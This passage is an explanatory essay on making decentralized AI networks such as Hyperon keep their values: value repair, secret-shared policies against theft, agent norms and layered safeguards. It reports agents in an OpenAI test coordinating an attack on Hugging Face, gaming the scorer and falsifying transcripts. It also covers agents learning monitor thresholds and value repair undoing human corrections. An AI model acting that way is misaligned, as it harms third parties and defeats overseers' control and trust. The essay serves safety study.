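These distances apply after repair. Just before a repair, they can be up to 2 units larger, so an agent that keeps working while it repairs itself may act on less secure values than the ceiling suggests.

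The checkpoint can use the same arithmetic. Suppose the agent is unsafe beyond a distance of 5 and has already reached 4. A change that adds 2 would take it to 6, so the checkpoint blocks the change. If the agent first runs a repair that halves its distance to 2, the same change takes it only to 4, and the checkpoint can allow it.

More capable systems can probably redesign more of themselves at once, which makes *m* larger. If *m* rises from 2 to 4 and then to 8 while *r* stays at 0.8, the ceiling rises from 8 to 16 and then to 32. If *m* keeps growing, there is no ceiling. To hold the ceiling at 8, the system would have to repair 20 percent of the distance in each round when *m* is 2, 33 percent when *m* is 4, and 50 percent when *m* is 8. In this model, ethics keeps up with ability only if repair improves as the system becomes able to change more of itself.

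Waiting longer between changes also helps. With *m* = 8 and one repair that leaves 80 percent, the ceiling is 32. Four such repairs between changes leave about 41 percent and lower the ceiling to 5.6. Goertzel reports a similar result, that with enough repair between changes, a single change no longer has to bring the system closer to its goals. He credits most of the result to an AI agent called Protomega. The result loosens his 2024 metagoal and makes the problem one of scheduling. But an owner who skips the wait gets the next upgrade sooner, so competition would favor the agents with the least time to recover.

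Nobody knows realistic values for *m* and *r*, and *r* may not be constant. Repair might work well until an agent loses the last few memories that explain a value, and then fail completely. Goertzel assumes that a system that possesses its goals would not fail suddenly in this way, so experiments need to test this assumption.

### Has anyone deleted a goal to find out?

Goertzel wrote in July that his team could run these tests on OmegaClaw and Hyperon right away, and that one agent with one monitored value would be enough for a first measurement. He said the experiments would be done soon. After the AGI-26 conference that month, he proposed in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that a group of OmegaClaw agents improve themselves step by step while people measure the results. No results from the deletion experiments seem to have appeared since, so Goertzel's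 view that OmegaClaw agents can already have goals rests on their design and his impressions of them.

The closest independent experiment is in *Layered Mutability*, where Tallam (2026) tested whether restoring an agent's written description of itself would restore its behavior. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, and its original description told it to be careful and aware of uncertainty. Tallam replaced that description with one that favored quick, decisive answers. The agent then dealt with simulated users who liked speed and confidence, and it could save a record of these interactions to its memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memory unchanged.

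Tallam gave the agent five risky tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment and installing a security fix with incomplete information. A larger model from the same family scored the agent's answers.

| Self-description | Memory from the decisive period | Decisive style | Awareness of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | No | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | No | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Decisive | Yes | 7.0 | 3.8 |
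| Careful again | Yes | 5.4 | 4.0 |

The decisive style had risen by 5 points, and about two-thirds of that increase (3.4 points, a ratio of 0.68) remained after the careful description returned. This supports Goertzel's idea that memory can preserve a disposition after the text that produced it is gone. It also shows that memory will preserve a bad disposition, since the agent kept rushing decisions about suspicious payments even though its instructions told it to be careful.

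The experiment was small, and it wasn't quite a deletion test. The agent never rebuilt the decisive description. It may simply have answered quickly because it read in its memory that users liked fast answers. To check this, Tallam would have needed an agent that kept the careful description throughout but met the same impatient users.

OmegaClaw experiments would also have to rule out the agents' language models as the source of any deleted value that returns, for example by deleting a custom that was absent from the models' training data. Goertzel is too quick to say that deleting a goal from the prompt of a present-day system leaves nothing to restore it, since fine-tuning puts many values in the model's weights.

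### Repairing the wrong value

The better an agent is at preserving its values, the harder it is to correct a mistake in what it learned. Suppose a care agent learned from its first customers to tell children about every fall their parents have. The network later decides that the agent should ask the parents first, and someone edits the rule. The agent's memories still support the old rule, so the repair process may treat the edit as damage and undo it.

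A reader who commented on Goertzel's post found this problem in the checkpoint too. The checkpoint compares the disruption from a change with the system's ability to recover, but doesn't measure whether the change is right. It could pass a harmless-looking change for the worse and block a large, badly needed correction. Goertzel wants goals to be able to change, and he proposes that developers supply a map from old structures to new ones so that repairs reattach in the right place. But a person or an AI still has to decide which changes should get a map.

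Tallam also points out that corrections work less well the longer people wait. Once a bad instruction has shaped the agent's memory, and perhaps its later training, restoring the original instruction no longer restores the original behavior. Reviewers therefore need to keep up with changes in memory and weights, which are much harder to inspect than a page of instructions.

Another reader noted that repairing one value can harm another. Suppose an agent repairs its commitment to honesty by strengthening the links between its memories and what it tells people. It may then reveal a patient's diagnosis to a neighbor who asks. A measure of honesty would show a full recovery, but the harm to privacy would go undetected unless the system measured privacy too.

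The dial can also miss an important change within a single value. It counts missing memories and broken links, but a care agent that now treats silence as consent might have every memory and link in place. Tallam's small experiment shows how much the choice of measure matters. The share of the change that survived was 68 percent when measured by decisive style and 94 percent when measured by awareness of uncertainty, which had fallen by 3.2 points and stayed 3 points below its original level.

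### From one stable agent to a stable network

A network's behavior could change even if every agent's goals stayed the same. Suppose ten of a network's 100 care agents sell patients' data and start out doing 10 percent of the work. Because the sales let them charge less, they do 10 percent more work each month, while the honest agents do the same amount as before. After two years, the agents that sell data do about 52 percent of the work, even though no agent has changed its goals.

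Owners can also replace agents. A new agent lacks the memories that let the old one restore its values, and the old one may take those memories with it. Storing them in a shared Atomspace would help, but then agents with different values would be repairing the same knowledge. An agent whose values favor sharing records might keep "repairing" a link that a more careful agent had just removed.

Repair also takes computing power. In Hyperon it would compete for attention with everything else the system does, so an attacker could weaken a value without altering it, by keeping the system too busy to repair it. Goertzel concludes that the minimum resources for repair should be "guaranteed from above, not left to compete in the market". That is sensible for a system with one owner, though it looks rather like the fixed protections he rejected in 2024. In a network without a single owner, it isn't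 clear who would guarantee the resources. Participants could vote either to reserve them or to use them for something more profitable. Each owner could also cut back repairs on their own machines, and patients would bear the consequences.

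## Could someone copy the network and remove its ethics?

Owners who dislike the network's rules can also leave and run their own version, called a fork. Hyperon's code is open, so they could download it and add any public knowledge the network has gathered. The fork's agents would not be subject to the original network's reputation scores, audits or votes, which apply only to the people and agents who stay.

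Hyperon's values might even be easier to remove than a language model's, because they are easier to find. Suppose a group copies a medical research agent that refuses to help make dangerous viruses. If the refusal has its own region of the Atomspace, along with the memories that support it and the rules that repair it, an engineer can find and delete the whole region. Such rules may protect a value against accidents and minor tampering, but not against someone who controls the entire system.

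In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel writes that he is generally happy for people to copy his work if they "make something cool with it". He makes an exception for an AGI moving quickly toward superintelligence, because someone could replace its beneficial goals with "their own selfish or nasty goals".

### What a copy would lose

Goertzel's first answer was his soft moat, the idea that a copy cut off from the network would be much weaker. How much that matters depends on who makes the copy and what they want to do with it. A group of twenty people who already know each other doesn't need the reputation scores that ten thousand strangers would use to decide whom to trust. Fresh knowledge is essential for trading shares but much less important for making a virus, because biological knowledge from last year is still usable. The group could also keep buying services from the network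 under false names.

Goertzel concedes that even a much weaker copy might be able to design a bioweapon. For example, if designing one took an ability of 60 on some scale, a copy at 70 could do it despite being far behind a network at 90.

### Keeping every stolen part below the danger level

In Part 2, Goertzel sets a target that doesn't depend on the size of the lead:

best system an adversary can extract < level at which a system could cause catastrophe < whole network

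"Extract" covers copying the network's knowledge, using its public code, capturing its machines, and training imitations on its output. The target applies to a given budget and period. For example, with a danger level of 60, a network at 90 would meet the target if the best system anyone could extract were at 40.

This is a sensible target, but it would be hard to check. Nobody has such a scale, and a stolen system might be at 40 overall but 65 in biology. A system that is harmless in the hands of a gang with $1 million might be dangerous in the hands of a state with $10 billion. Thieves could also combine what they stole with AI from elsewhere. If a free language model could reach 60 without Hyperon, hiding parts of Hyperon would not keep thieves below the danger level.

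### Which part would the network hide?

Goertzel concentrates on how PLN, Hyperon's reasoning method, chooses its next step, which is the hardest part of its work. He doesn't think anyone can write a formula for this, so the system has to learn how to choose. It reasons slowly and badly at first, records which choices worked, and uses the patterns in those records to choose better next time.

Lessons from one field can improve reasoning in another. For example, the system might learn in biology to check whether two measurements came from the same laboratory before counting them as separate evidence. In finance, it might learn to check whether two news stories relied on the same source. From these lessons it could learn a general rule about when evidence is independent and apply it in law or medicine. Goertzel expects a policy learned across many fields to be far better than one learned in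 a single field, so someone who copied only the finance part of the network would get a weaker reasoner.

But a thief could copy the finished policy. To prevent this, Goertzel proposes splitting the policy among many machines, which would use it together without ever reassembling it. He calls this cryptographic laterality. He would also split the most sensitive records of past reasoning, since someone could use them to relearn the policy. Public facts, logical rules and most of the reasoning would stay in ordinary form, because calculating with split information is slow.

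### How to use a secret without revealing it

Secret sharing splits information among several holders so that a large enough group can recover it, but a smaller group learns nothing. Suppose the secret is 7. Someone picks a random number, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Anna gets the line's height at *x* = 1, which is 10. Ben gets the height at *x* = 2, which is 13, and Carla gets the height at *x* = 3, which is 16.

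Any two of them can recover the secret. Anna and Ben can see that the line rises by 3 from 10 to 13, so they go back one step from 10 and find 7. Anna can't do this alone, because lines with many different starting points pass through her 10. Real schemes work with remainders after division by a prime number, so that someone with too few shares can't narrow down the possibilities. They use curves instead of lines when more than two holders must agree. *Giskard* (2026), a paper on decentralized machine learning, gives the general rule that with a random polynomial of degree *t*, any *t* + 1 shares recover the secret and *t* shares reveal nothing about it.

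Secure multiparty computation lets the holders calculate with secrets that none of them can see. Suppose they also share the number 5, using the line *y* = 5 + 2*x*, so Anna, Ben and Carla hold 7, 9 and 11. Each adds their two shares, which gives 17, 22 and 27. Any two of these results are enough to calculate 12, the sum of the secrets 7 and 5, although nobody has revealed either secret.

Multiplication takes more work. If each holder multiplies their two shares, the results are 70, 117 and 176. These lie on a curve instead of a line, so finding the answer, 35, takes all three. To get back to a line, the holders have to exchange messages, and a long calculation needs many exchanges.

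In Hyperon, the machines would use these methods to apply the hidden policy. Say an agent is investigating why a drug damages the liver, and it has three possible next steps. The machines would score all three using their shares and reveal only the best one, such as checking how the drug interacts with alcohol. The agent would never see the scores or the policy that produced them.

Machines also come and go in an open network, which ordinary secret sharing often can't handle, as Goyal, Kothapalli and colleagues point out in *Storing and Retrieving Secrets on a Blockchain*. A thief might take Anna's share in January and Ben's in June. To guard against this, the holders can regularly change their shares without changing the secret. Adding the line *y* = 4*x* changes the shares from 10, 13 and 16 to 14, 21 and 28, which still give the secret, 7. A thief who combines Anna's old 10 with Ben's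 new 21 gets −1 instead of 7. But the holders also have to delete their old shares, and others can't easily confirm that they have.

Benhamouda et al. designed a system for public blockchains in which small committees take turns holding the secret. Nobody knows who is on a committee until its members have done their work and erased their shares. The system can withstand an attacker who controls about a quarter of the participants at any time, even one who keeps moving between machines.

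### More danger, more approvals

Goertzel wants the level of approval to rise with the risk of the task. The table gives his four levels, with examples added.

| Risk | What the task needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Ordinary reasoning on one machine | Summarizing a patient's blood tests |
| Moderate, involving several machines | Review by a small committee | Comparing treatments at three hospitals |
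| High impact, combining several fields | Enough share-holding machines to merge the conclusions | Redesigning a harmless virus to deliver a drug |
| Possible catastrophe | A broad quorum and a governance review | Predicting which mutations help a virus spread |

He would match the approvals to the knowledge the task requires. The question about mutations might need approval from well-regarded machines in biology, chemistry, security and ethics, and from independent validators and a governance quorum.

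This part of the proposal connects ethics to capability most directly. As the network gained more dangerous abilities, more participants would have to agree before anyone could use them. A vote alone wouldn't stop someone who has the whole program on a laptop, but nobody can run the protected calculation without most of the shares.

The approvals have to cover the parts that the reasoning needs. A task's records might list forty machines even though one did all the difficult reasoning, and a thief would then need only that machine. Goertzel therefore wants the reasoning to fail when essential participants are missing. Under his definition, losing any one of them would make it fail, so a single broken machine could stop urgent medical work. A more practical requirement would be that no group below a certain size can reach the conclusion.

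Requiring many shares also gives a minority the power to refuse. If 100 machines hold shares and a calculation needs 67, any 34 can block it. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) considers the main risk of AI models trained and run by decentralized networks to be that nobody can switch one off alone. Participants who earn money from such a model will also be reluctant to leave. With a split policy, objectors could at least stop the most dangerous tasks without persuading everyone else to shut the model down. However, they could also block useful work, such as developing a vaccine, until somebody paid them.

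A machine's participation in a calculation doesn't necessarily amount to meaningful consent. If its software accepts every request automatically, its owner may never know what the task was. Somebody also has to decide how dangerous each task is. A group designing a virus could ask on Monday how well it survives in cold air and on Thursday how the immune system recognizes it, and each question might need only the lowest level of approval.

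### Ways around the protection

Goertzel names imitation as the main remaining attack. The network would hide its policy but reveal the policy's choices, so someone who collected enough of those choices could train a copy to make similar ones. He proposes limiting the number of requests, watching for unusual patterns and planting decoy tasks to catch imitators. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day per account, an attacker with 1,000 accounts could still collect a million examples a day.

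He would also make the policy depend on information that keeps changing, such as participants' current reputations, so that a copy would soon be out of date. That should work for tasks that depend on who is available and trustworthy today, but less well for general skill in biology, since a month-old copy could still reason well about a virus.

Splitting the policy also does not stop an authorized group from misusing it. If enough participants agree to a harmful request, the calculation still works as designed. Goertzel would add rules for screening and refusing tasks, but the network would have to protect those rules too.

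A small group could use false identities to look like a broad quorum, the same Sybil attack that threatens ratings and votes. Weighting the shares by wealth would avoid counting false accounts but give rich participants more power. The online thread *How should a blockchain keep a secret?* describes blockchains where validators, the computers that confirm transactions, can recover a shared secret only if they jointly hold more than 66 percent of the stake. If ASI:Chain worked this way, a few large token holders might be able to open the policy together.

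Goertzel also warns that one debugging log with the policy in readable form could ruin the scheme. And if one machine learned the policy and then split it into shares, that machine's owner could keep the original. To avoid this, the machines would have to learn the policy using shares as well, which would take far more computation than using it to choose a step.

The protection would also be weakest at the beginning, before the network had built up much hidden experience. Anyone who copied the system then could keep improving the copy alone. This early period might be the most dangerous if the network's abilities grew faster than its hidden experience.

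Goertzel argues that the scheme needn't make Hyperon much less capable. If there are many good ways to choose reasoning steps, its builders can pick one that is spread across the network and lose little capability. But by the same argument, a policy that fits on one machine could be nearly as good, and a rival could train one with Hyperon's open code. The rival would need its own experience in many fields, which might be too expensive for a gang but not for a large company or a state.

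### Slower and harder to inspect

Calculating with shares takes time because machines have to wait for one another. If each choice needed five rounds of messages between continents, at a tenth of a second per round, a thousand choices would take about eight minutes and a million would take almost six days. The number of messages can also grow quickly. When every machine has to contact every other, 10 machines send 90 messages per round, and 1,000 machines send 999,000.

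Some of the overhead is shrinking. Konring, for example, developed much more efficient proofs that holders have passed on their shares correctly. But Goertzel would still use shares only for the few most valuable choices, and the fewer choices the network protects, the easier it may be for a thief to do without those choices. A thief who had everything else could make up for the missing policy by using extra computing power to try many possible steps and keep whatever worked.

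The hidden policy also conflicts with one of Goertzel's main arguments for Hyperon, that the public could inspect its reasoning. People could still read each step the system took, but they couldn't see why it chose that step over thousands of others. Every visible step might be logical even if the policy had begun steering medical research toward the most profitable drugs.

Goertzel would have the network publish commitments, which act like sealed fingerprints of the data and make later changes detectable. It would also use proofs that reveal one fact, such as that the machines used the approved version of the policy, without revealing the rest. Such a proof wouldn't show that the approved version was good. Hiding the policy would also make testing harder. Goertzel wants researchers to damage copies of a system to see whether its values recover, but to test the complete system they would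 need a copy of the hidden policy. That would mean creating another split copy or trusting a few testers with the policy.

### A tested alternative

Long's company, Pluralis Research, has tested a way to protect neural networks with less computation. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes dividing a model's layers among participants so that nobody holds the whole model. Someone could still leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every part. To prevent this, neighboring machines keep changing their parts in ways that cancel each other out.

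Multiplication gives a rough idea of how this works. One machine multiplies a number by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply it by 30. They then change their numbers to 12 and 2.5, and later to 60 and 0.5, which still give 30. A thief who combines the 12 from one day with the 0.5 from another multiplies by 6 instead of 30.

In the experiments, 10,000 such changes barely affected the performance of two small language models, as long as the machines kept high-precision copies of the weights. With a change every 30 seconds, one of the models ran about 3 percent slower. After collecting all the mismatched parts, a thief still needed at least 60 percent of the computing required to train the model from scratch. Needing that much computing would deter someone who wanted to sell a cheap copy, but probably not a state that could afford to train its own model.

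Long and colleagues simulated the network on a single machine and assumed that most participants were honest. They admit that hiding the weights prevents safety evaluations and could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown. Their method protects a neural network's weights, so it is only indirect evidence that Goertzel's plan for a reasoning policy would work. But they measured how much a thief would save, which nobody has done for Hyperon.

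### Has anyone built or checked Goertzel's version?

There seems to be no working version of cryptographic laterality. Goertzel published it about a week after having the idea, called his detailed write-up a first stab, and said he was just getting started on the mathematics. Proofs exist for secret sharing and secure multiparty computation under certain conditions, but they don't show that anything a thief could extract would be too weak to cause a catastrophe, which is the claim that matters most here.

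The valuable policy doesn't seem to exist yet either. Goertzel wrote that his OmegaClaw agents were running without sophisticated control over their inferences. ASI:Chain, the blockchain that would run the protected calculations, was still a test network for developers when the ASI Alliance announced it. The only outside coverage seems to be a short Traders Union item, *Ben Goertzel*, which repeats his description without assessing it.

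Goertzel's team could test the central assumption without cryptography. They could train one Hyperon system to reason in ten harmless fields and a second in only one, and give a third ten times the computing power but no learned policy. If the second or third system did nearly as well as the first on difficult new problems, hiding the full policy would offer little protection.

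## What have groups of AI agents done in practice?

Hiding part of the network might stop a thief from using a copy, but it wouldn't make the network's members behave well. Supporters expect members to develop good norms as they work together and respond to one another. Experiments show that groups of AI agents form norms. In July 2026, more than a thousand agents formed norms without anyone planning it, and most of the agents went on to attack a company.

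### How agents settle on a convention

A convention is a pattern of behavior that a group shares even though a different one would have worked as well, such as greeting people with a handshake. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models form conventions without a leader. In the main experiment, 24 agents running on the same model met in random pairs, and each picked one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five meetings, but nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group.

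The groups settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, this happened by round 15. Groups of 200 agents also settled on one.

More surprisingly, a group of agents developed a bias that testing new agents one by one would have missed. In an experiment with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 percent of first meetings, which is statistically no different from a coin toss. By the third meeting they chose it 56.3 percent of the time, and the preference kept growing as they met. This happened because the agents reacted to failure differently depending on the letters they had played. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next about 85 percent of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45 percent of the time.

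Ashery and colleagues then tested how many agents that always used the other letter were needed to overturn an established convention. Depending on the model and the letter, it took from 2 percent of the group, or one agent in 48, to 67 percent. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 percent. If the threshold is low in an open network, a few agents that are always honest might spread honesty, but an attacker with a few false accounts might also spread a harmful convention.

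The experiment provides little evidence about whether the norms would be good, because no letter is better than another and agreement between two agents harms nobody outside the game. Suppose care agents from several companies have to keep consistent records, and they settle on recording a fall only when the patient complains. That rule would keep the records as consistent as a better rule would, and the patients would have no part in choosing it.

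### Generosity over ten generations

Another experiment gave agents a reason to be selfish. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents played a game in which each started with ten units of a resource. In every round, half of them could give units to a partner, who received twice the amount given. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its units.

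No two agents met twice, so a donor could benefit from being generous only through its reputation. Each donor could see what its partner had given in the previous round and how the partner's recipient in that round had treated others.

After 12 rounds, the richest six agents went on to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times with each of three models. In a second version, a donor could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the partner's units.

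| Model | Cooperation over ten generations | Meetings in which agents punished | Effect of allowing punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose in three of five runs | 0.06% | Groups became richer |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Uneven, with several collapses | 14.29% | Groups became much poorer |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly in all five runs | 1.65% | Little change |

All three models are now old, so their ranking matters less than how much their societies differed under the same rules. A network can't assume that its reputation system will produce cooperation with every model its members might use.

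The generosity of the first agents may matter as well. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50 to 54 percent of their units in the three Claude runs that succeeded, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group that starts below some threshold never recovers. Five runs are too few to establish this, but if it is true, the first few hundred members of a network could shape its habits long after they have left.

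It's also unclear how much the agents learned from one another. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each company's training could have caused these differences, whatever happened in the game. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) tests for this with a comparison group in which success doesn't affect which strategies survive. If generosity rises there too, selection can't be the reason. The agents in that study also don't know the rules of their market, so they can't plan around them.

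Even real cooperation between agents can be unwelcome. Vallinder and Hughes point out that nobody would want rival companies' agents to cooperate on prices, and they leave open how to build agents that cooperate only when it benefits society.

### Agents outside the laboratory

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, looks more like an open network than either experiment does. Ruan, citing an analysis by Yee and Sharma, reports that it had more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,700, fewer than one in eight, were active during the first three weeks studied.

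Neither number measures how often a person had told an agent what to write. If an owner asks an agent to post something kind and other agents imitate it, the result looks like a norm that agents created, though a person started it. To find norms that came from the agents, researchers would have to separate the posts people asked for from unprompted ones. They would also need to check whether agents that praise honesty on Moltbook are more honest when they do paid work.

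Ruan also cites La Serenissima, a 2025 simulation of an economy run by agents. During crises, 31.4 percent of the agents deceived others, though nothing explicitly rewarded them for it. The deceivers gathered wealth more than three times as fast as honest agents. Ruan blames a lack of institutions that punish deception. Independent researchers should check that explanation, because Ruan works for a foundation that is building such institutions. Still, the result counts against the idea that interaction alone produces honesty, since agents in this economy profited from deceiving each other.

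### Twelve hundred agents find one another

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. A fault in the test gave some agents an impossible task. While looking for a way to cheat, these agents noticed traces of others in a shared system, and one set up a message board there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages.

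Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board by July 13 and had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. On July 11, some of them began an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and about 700 agents eventually joined. By that afternoon, roughly 60 percent of the board's traffic was about the attack.

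The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the program scoring their work operated, so that they could all pass. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their assignment and joined anyway. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part, but the others carried on.

The agents organized themselves quickly. About ten hours after the board opened, a newly arrived agent took on the job of coordinator. While it was active, it sent an estimated 10 percent of assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

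The agents also developed norms for working together. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared projects, and they warned newcomers away from information that might disqualify them. Some agents that thought they had already ruined their own chances ran risky experiments so that the rest could learn from the results. People would admire a hospital team that divided its work sensibly, looked after new colleagues and made sacrifices for one another, but here the same habits made the attack more effective. The norms covered how agents on the board treated each other, not how they treated Hugging Face.

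Much of this effort went into trying to get around a check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never put in place. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. Hundreds of agents spent days on this, and they didn't correct the mistake despite all their messages.

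### One developer's agents, under test

The incident is strong evidence that communication can spread harmful behavior among agents and make them more effective at it. Agents working together reached goals that the investigators judged they couldn't have reached alone.

This case is weaker evidence about decentralized networks. All the agents came from one developer, and they were taking a test that asked them to break into software. They had no customers, no reputations to protect and no deposits to lose, and nobody outside the group could complain to it. Supporters of an open network could reasonably argue that rules on reputation and deposits would have stopped many agents from joining.

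Ratings would have helped only if they came from the right people, though. The agents on the board were one another's customers and would probably have given the coordinator excellent ratings. A permanent public record might have helped more. But the agents had also looked into falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsified parts. An agent can still make a false entry on a blockchain, which only stops it from changing the entry later.

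The account has some weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators write that, apart from the cuts they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also published its own report, and the investigators did not check its claims.

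Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, compare the incident to the spread of a disease, with messages carrying the behavior from agent to agent. They suggest asking whether a dangerous behavior, once it appears, dies out or reaches most of a network. For example, if ten agents adopt a behavior and each adopter passes it to 0.8 others on average, it will reach about 50 agents in total and then stop. If each passes it to 1.2 others, it will keep spreading until few agents are left to persuade.

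Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had the same kind of broken task, and many ran on the same model, so they might have behaved alike without any contact. To measure how much communication spread this behavior, researchers would have to give identical agents identical tasks and let only half of them communicate.

### How acceptable agents form a harmful group

According to Ruan, the 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and more than forty co-authors, divides group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination can happen without bad motives, even when each agent does its assigned job. Suppose ten hospitals each have an agent that must keep enough of a certain medicine in stock. One agent hears a rumor of a shortage and doubles its order. The other nine see this and double theirs, which causes the shortage they were all trying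 to avoid.

Agents that run on the same model are especially likely to copy each other's errors, because whatever persuades one tends to persuade the rest. The false belief about OpenAI's scorer spread even though the agents had every reason to want the truth. A convenient error, such as the idea that patients don't mind sharing their records, would probably last even longer.

A group can also spread responsibility so widely that no member seems to do anything wrong. Suppose one agent lists elderly people who live alone, another writes them a friendly letter, and a third sets up a page to take payments. Together they have run a fraud, although each carried out an ordinary request. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "problem of many hands", which they warn makes it hard to hold anyone accountable.

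Incentives can keep the group together once it has formed. An agent that reported the message board to OpenAI would have lost the help of hundreds of other agents and probably its best chance of a passing score. In a market, an agent that reports a profitable partner loses income, and the person it protects may never learn of the report.

Franco and Gershenson prove that safety tests on individual agents can't rule out such groups. In a simplified version of their argument, there are four agents:

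- A1 does nothing but send the number 1.
- A2 does nothing but send the number 2.
- B1 does something dangerous if it receives a 1.
- B2 does something dangerous if it receives a 2.

Agents A1, A2, B1 and B2 are each harmless alone. A1 is safe with B2, and A2 is safe with B1, so an approved list that allows every safe pair has to include all four agents. But that list also allows A1 and B1, which are dangerous together.

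An inspector could expose B1 by sending it every possible message. Franco and Gershenson therefore also describe a dangerous program split into two parts, neither of which is dangerous by itself. One agent runs the first part and sends the result to another agent, which runs the second. Neither agent ever runs a dangerous program, whatever messages it receives. If the two have different owners and each owner checks only their own agent, nobody sees the whole program. Someone who could read both agents' records would have a better chance of recognizing the danger, but it could still be very hard.

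The number of possible situations also grows quickly as agents are added. If each agent can be in 1,000 states, ten agents have 10³⁰ possible combinations. Franco and Gershenson show that, in the worst case, a system can be extremely hard to check even when each member is easy to check.

These proofs are about guarantees and don't show how often real groups go wrong. Franco and Gershenson accept that people can build safe agents, but they deny that anyone can fully verify an agent's safety in general. A network that admits any agent that passes a test would therefore have to keep watching how its members interact.

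### Four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues have proposed the most detailed plan for doing this. It has four layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. The table compares these layers with the nearest equivalents in the plans of SingularityNET, Hyperon and their supporters.

| Layer | Tomašev and colleagues | SingularityNET and Hyperon |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Gated contact with the outside world, verified owners, deposits and automatic pauses | Open entry for anyone with the development kit, token payments and a prototype reputation system |
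| Safety of each agent | Certified standards before entry, and a reliable way to stop the agent | Taught values and metagoals that keep them stable |
| Monitoring | Trained overseers with the power to intervene, and alarms with secret settings | Public inspection of readable reasoning, and ratings from participants |
| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance and international rules | Token votes and a proposed constitution |

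In the market layer, each agent would register a role and get access only to what that role requires. An agent that runs code could reach one that holds patients' data only through a slow, closely watched gateway. Automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would respond to sudden jumps in activity. They might raise fees for a few agents at first and, in an emergency, pause all nonessential activity. Agents would also pay for making shared resources worse. For example, an agent that filled a common database with text that was 95 percent redundant would pay a high fee because it would slow everyone else's searches.

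The agent layer requires that authorized people can stop an agent and any work it has handed to others. In the Hugging Face incident, stopping the coordinator alone wouldn't have stopped the agents further down the chain, because they already had their assignments. Each agent would also need protection against instructions hidden in web pages, databases or other agents' messages. Ruan cites a test of ten realistic settings in which attacks combining several methods succeeded 84 percent of the time, so current defenses fall far short of what this layer needs.

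Monitors would look for sudden gains in a group's abilities and for clusters of agents that are becoming unusually close or powerful. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the alarm thresholds secret, change them, and hide from the agents how the monitoring works, because they expect capable agents to learn where a threshold is and stay just below it. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with a network that publishes its code and lets anyone inspect its rules. OpenAI's agents planned their cheating around a published description of the test, and they would presumably have studied a public alarm just as carefully.

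In the regulatory layer, a court could hold a group of agents responsible as a single body, much as it holds a company responsible for what its employees do together. Insurers would charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover those without adequate controls. Governments would have to agree on minimum standards, or dangerous agents could move to the country with the weakest rules.

The layers add much less protection if they fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the four layers misses one harmful action in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one harmful action in 10,000 gets past all of them. If all four rely on the same language model and miss the same cases, one in ten gets through.

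### Insulated markets and open participation

The two approaches disagree most about contact with the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues want the market separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information only through approved channels, and a person would check important payments, messages and code before they took effect. SingularityNET's agents are supposed to serve real customers, and Goertzel expects agents to learn their values by taking part in human life. A care agent that can't call a family or order medicine will cause less harm, but it will also get fewer of the corrections it is supposed to learn from.

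Tomašev and colleagues call a version of this conflict the leakage problem. A market of agents is valuable because it affects the real world, but every channel through which it does so is also a possible way out. Too many requests could also overwhelm the people guarding these channels, just as they could overwhelm experts who review agents' work.

The Hugging Face incident is a reason not to rely too much on either approach. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they found a channel that nobody had meant them to use, so isolation can fail even when one company controls every machine. An open network would give agents ways to find each other, exchange messages and pay for help, so a group with a harmful plan wouldn't have to discover a hidden channel.

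Insulation also requires a gatekeeper. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their plan needs some central enforcement, and that powerful people or the agents themselves could capture that enforcement. Goertzel's supporters would see this as a return to the concentrated control they want to escape. But without a gatekeeper, a network's members would have to agree on a pause during an attack, and OpenAI's agents went from 50 participants to several hundred attackers in about three days.

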